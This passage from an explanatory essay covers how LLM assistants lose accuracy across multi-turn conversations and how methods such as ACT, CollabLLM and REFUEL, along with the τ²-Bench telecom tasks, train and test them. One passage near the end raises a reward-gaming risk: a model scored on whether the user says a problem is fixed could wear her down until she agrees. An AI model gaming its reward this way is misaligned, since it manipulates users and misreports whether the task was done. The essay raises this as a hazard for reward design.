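One cause was that models answered too early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. In the internet example, the model would decide after the first message that the router had frozen. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction from the start and 59.1 with split instructions. Reminders raised the split-instruction score to 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, and to 76.6 when the user repeated everything once at the end.

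The models were finished assistants, and their developers usually train with preference labels as well as demonstrations, so these results are not evidence against SFT in particular. If anything, they suggest that the usual combination did not prepare models well for gradual requests.

Newer models have improved, but not by much. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16, and the older GPT-4o lost 19. These point losses are not directly comparable with the percentages above.

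The drop also appears in other kinds of conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found it in questions that require several facts, even when the model could look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. The later questions may have been harder, an explanation that Laban's design rules out by keeping the task the same.

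Li's team also tested how much a model's own earlier replies lowered its scores. They took finished conversations, kept the user messages, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average, compared with an average loss of about 19 points from splitting the instructions. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference, so shorter conversations did not explain the improvement.

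The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because repeated runs did not always give the same result. DeepSeek V3.2 did 15 points worse without its earlier replies. A model's earlier replies can therefore mislead it, as the compounding-error argument predicts, but they can also contain useful work. Deleting them all removes the useful work too, so the 2.7 points may understate the harm done by the bad replies.

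### Training on how the conversation ends

If a good reply is one that leads to a good conversation, developers can train on the ending. An early attempt, from 2024, concerned clarifying questions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, called their method action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). It starts with pairs of replies in which one takes the right action, either asking or answering, and the other takes the wrong one. Training then proceeds as follows:

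1. The model writes its own reply at some point in a stored conversation.
2. If it answers when it should ask, or the reverse, its reply becomes the rejected one in the pair.
3. Otherwise, a language model plays the user until the model being trained gives a final answer.
4. An automatic check compares that answer with the correct one, and the whole attempt becomes the preferred or the rejected example.
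5. DPO updates the model on the new pair.

The researchers compared ACT with SFT on the stored conversations and with ordinary DPO. For DPO, they treated replies from a larger Gemini model as better than replies from a smaller one. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model's final database query returned the right result.

| Training conversations | SFT | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
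| 50 | 21.9% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 45.3% | 48.0% |
| 250 | 51.0% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| 14,000 | 63.1% | – | – |

On this task, SFT seems mainly to have needed more examples. ACT's advantage over SFT shrank from about 22 points to about 1 as the data grew. At 250 conversations, ordinary DPO fell behind SFT, which chose correctly between asking and answering 99.8% of the time. SFT on all 14,000 conversations did better than ACT on 250, although nobody ran ACT on the full set.

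Chen's team used 50 conversations about financial questions to test which parts of ACT improved the answers that models gave after asking a clarifying question. Training on the stored pairs alone scored 40.5, below SFT's 43.5. Adding the model's own replies raised the score to 50.1, and simulating the rest of the conversation raised it to 57.2.

CollabLLM applies the same idea to longer collaborations. For each reply, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user for the next few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score is the sum of task success, a length penalty and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Wu's team trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it with simulated users. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with an original article that the simulated user was trying to recreate.

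| Version of the model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passed tests | Mathematics problems solved | Interactivity on the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68, 42, 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78, 41, 52 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

The paper's headline gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity are for online DPO over the prompted model. Over SFT, the average gains are about 13% and 21%. Some differences are also small in absolute terms. The mathematics set had 200 problems, so the three-point gain over SFT is at most six problems.

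The SFT model had also learned from conversations that the researchers built by choosing the replies with the highest conversation-level rewards, so its training data already reflected the signal that this comparison might seem to test. The online versions added practice on their own conversations and further training.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. This is valuable evidence from real users, but the study didn't test an SFT version, and the task didn't involve troubleshooting.

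Judging a whole conversation does not show which reply mattered. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, address this with a method called REFUEL. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two alternative replies, and continues the conversation from each one to the end. A reward model then scores each complete conversation. Because the conversations are identical up to that turn, the difference between their scores estimates how much the choice of reply mattered. Chance events later in the conversation make any single estimate noisy, but their effects average out over many pairs.

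Training adjusts the model's probabilities to fit these differences:

(1/η) · ( log [π(A) / πₜ(A)] − log [π(B) / πₜ(B)] ) ≈ r(conversation with A) − r(conversation with B)

Here πₜ is the model before the update, and η controls how far each update moves it. The left side has the same form as the comparison inside the DPO loss, but the right side contains the scores of finished conversations. In the internet example, the model would become more likely to ask about the light if conversations that began with that question tended to score higher than those that began with the list.

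An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B in long conversations, where Llama-3.1-70B also simulated the user and GPT-4 judged the conversations. It also outperformed models trained with DPO, especially in later turns. These results support training on the model's own conversations rather than stored ones. Gao and colleagues did not compare REFUEL with SFT, so the results do not show whether demonstrations would have been enough.

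### When the user has to act

None of these tasks includes a user handling a router. The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) come closer. A simulated customer has a simulated phone with a problem such as missing mobile data. The model being tested can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The model therefore has to work out the fault and talk the customer through the fix.

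The researchers combined small faults, each with a known solution, into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 of them. Success depends only on the system's final state, such as whether the phone has service, so a model that gives rude or confusing replies still gets full marks if the phone works.

When the benchmark launched in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Much newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a historical baseline, and the comparisons within the study are more informative. When Barres's team also gave the model control of the phone, leaving no user to guide, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25 points higher. Guiding a user therefore accounted for much of the difficulty, but even without a user, scores fell as tasks needed more actions.

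Models also tended to do better in tasks where the customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator who confirms each step than in those where the customer was an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms baffling and shares information only when asked. When the researchers specified no personality, models did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

Simulated customers also introduce errors. Two annotators checked 50 telecom conversations and found that the customer made a mistake in eight, and that three of these mistakes made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect model would score about 94%. The simulator was more reliable here than in the benchmark's shopping and airline tasks, where it made mistakes in 40% and 47% of conversations. Barres's team attribute this to the phone's settings, which limit what the customer can do and report.

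That reliability has a drawback for training. *InfoPO* (2026), which trains models to work with users, instructs the simulated telecom customer to carry out requests promptly and accurately, check the phone before describing it, and keep cooperating if the model is making progress. These rules make the test fairer, but they exclude the user who restarts the wrong device and writes "Done". Training only with reliable customers gives a model little incentive to learn to check whether a step really happened.

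### What a working connection does not measure

Troubleshooting needs preference labels less than is usually argued, because the provider can often see whether the connection is back. Instead of relying on a judge's opinion, developers can run SFT on the conversations that ended in a fix, use the outcome as a reward, or pair successes with failures for DPO. ACT takes the last approach. Although this is a preference method, ACT's labels come from stored answers and automatic checks rather than anyone's preferences.

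Most of the evidence for outcome signals comes from tasks with a reference answer, such as database queries, code and mathematics. On these tasks, conversation-level training beat SFT by a wide margin when data was scarce and modestly otherwise. REFUEL relied on a reward model, so it is better evidence for using judgements of whole conversations. The telecom tasks show that models can fail at guiding the user as well as at diagnosing the problem, but the study that introduced the benchmark did not train any models, so it does not show which signal would correct this.

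Outcomes also need careful definition. If "fixed" means that the user said so, a model could earn its reward by wearing her down until she agrees. Checking the connection avoids that problem but would still treat a three-minute repair and a ninety-minute one as equal. Developers can add penalties for some things they can measure, as CollabLLM does for length. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) also measures whether the model told the user everything essential, such as a flight time or a refund rule.

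It is harder to write a check for patience and clarity. A message can contain every necessary instruction and still confuse the retired librarian, and a model that repeats a step calmly may reach the same result as one that makes her feel foolish. Soothing an upset user raises the problems with tone and approval that affect chatbots generally. Users' own judgements are useful here, but of these training experiments, only CollabLLM's study of document writing collected them.

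The study also shows why such judgements matter for deciding when to stop asking. One participant complained that the assistant requested information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, training increased how often the model asked for clarification, from 16% to 53% of ambiguous questions and from 10% to 28% of clear ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how annoying people find an unnecessary question compared with a wrong answer.

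Deciding when to give up involves a similar trade-off. The telecom benchmark includes some faults that the model cannot fix and has to pass to a human, but often the decision has no right answer. Suppose that another twenty minutes of tests would give a 30% chance of restoring the connection, and a technician could come tomorrow. Someone with a deadline tonight may want to carry on, while someone who has already spent an hour on the problem may prefer to wait.
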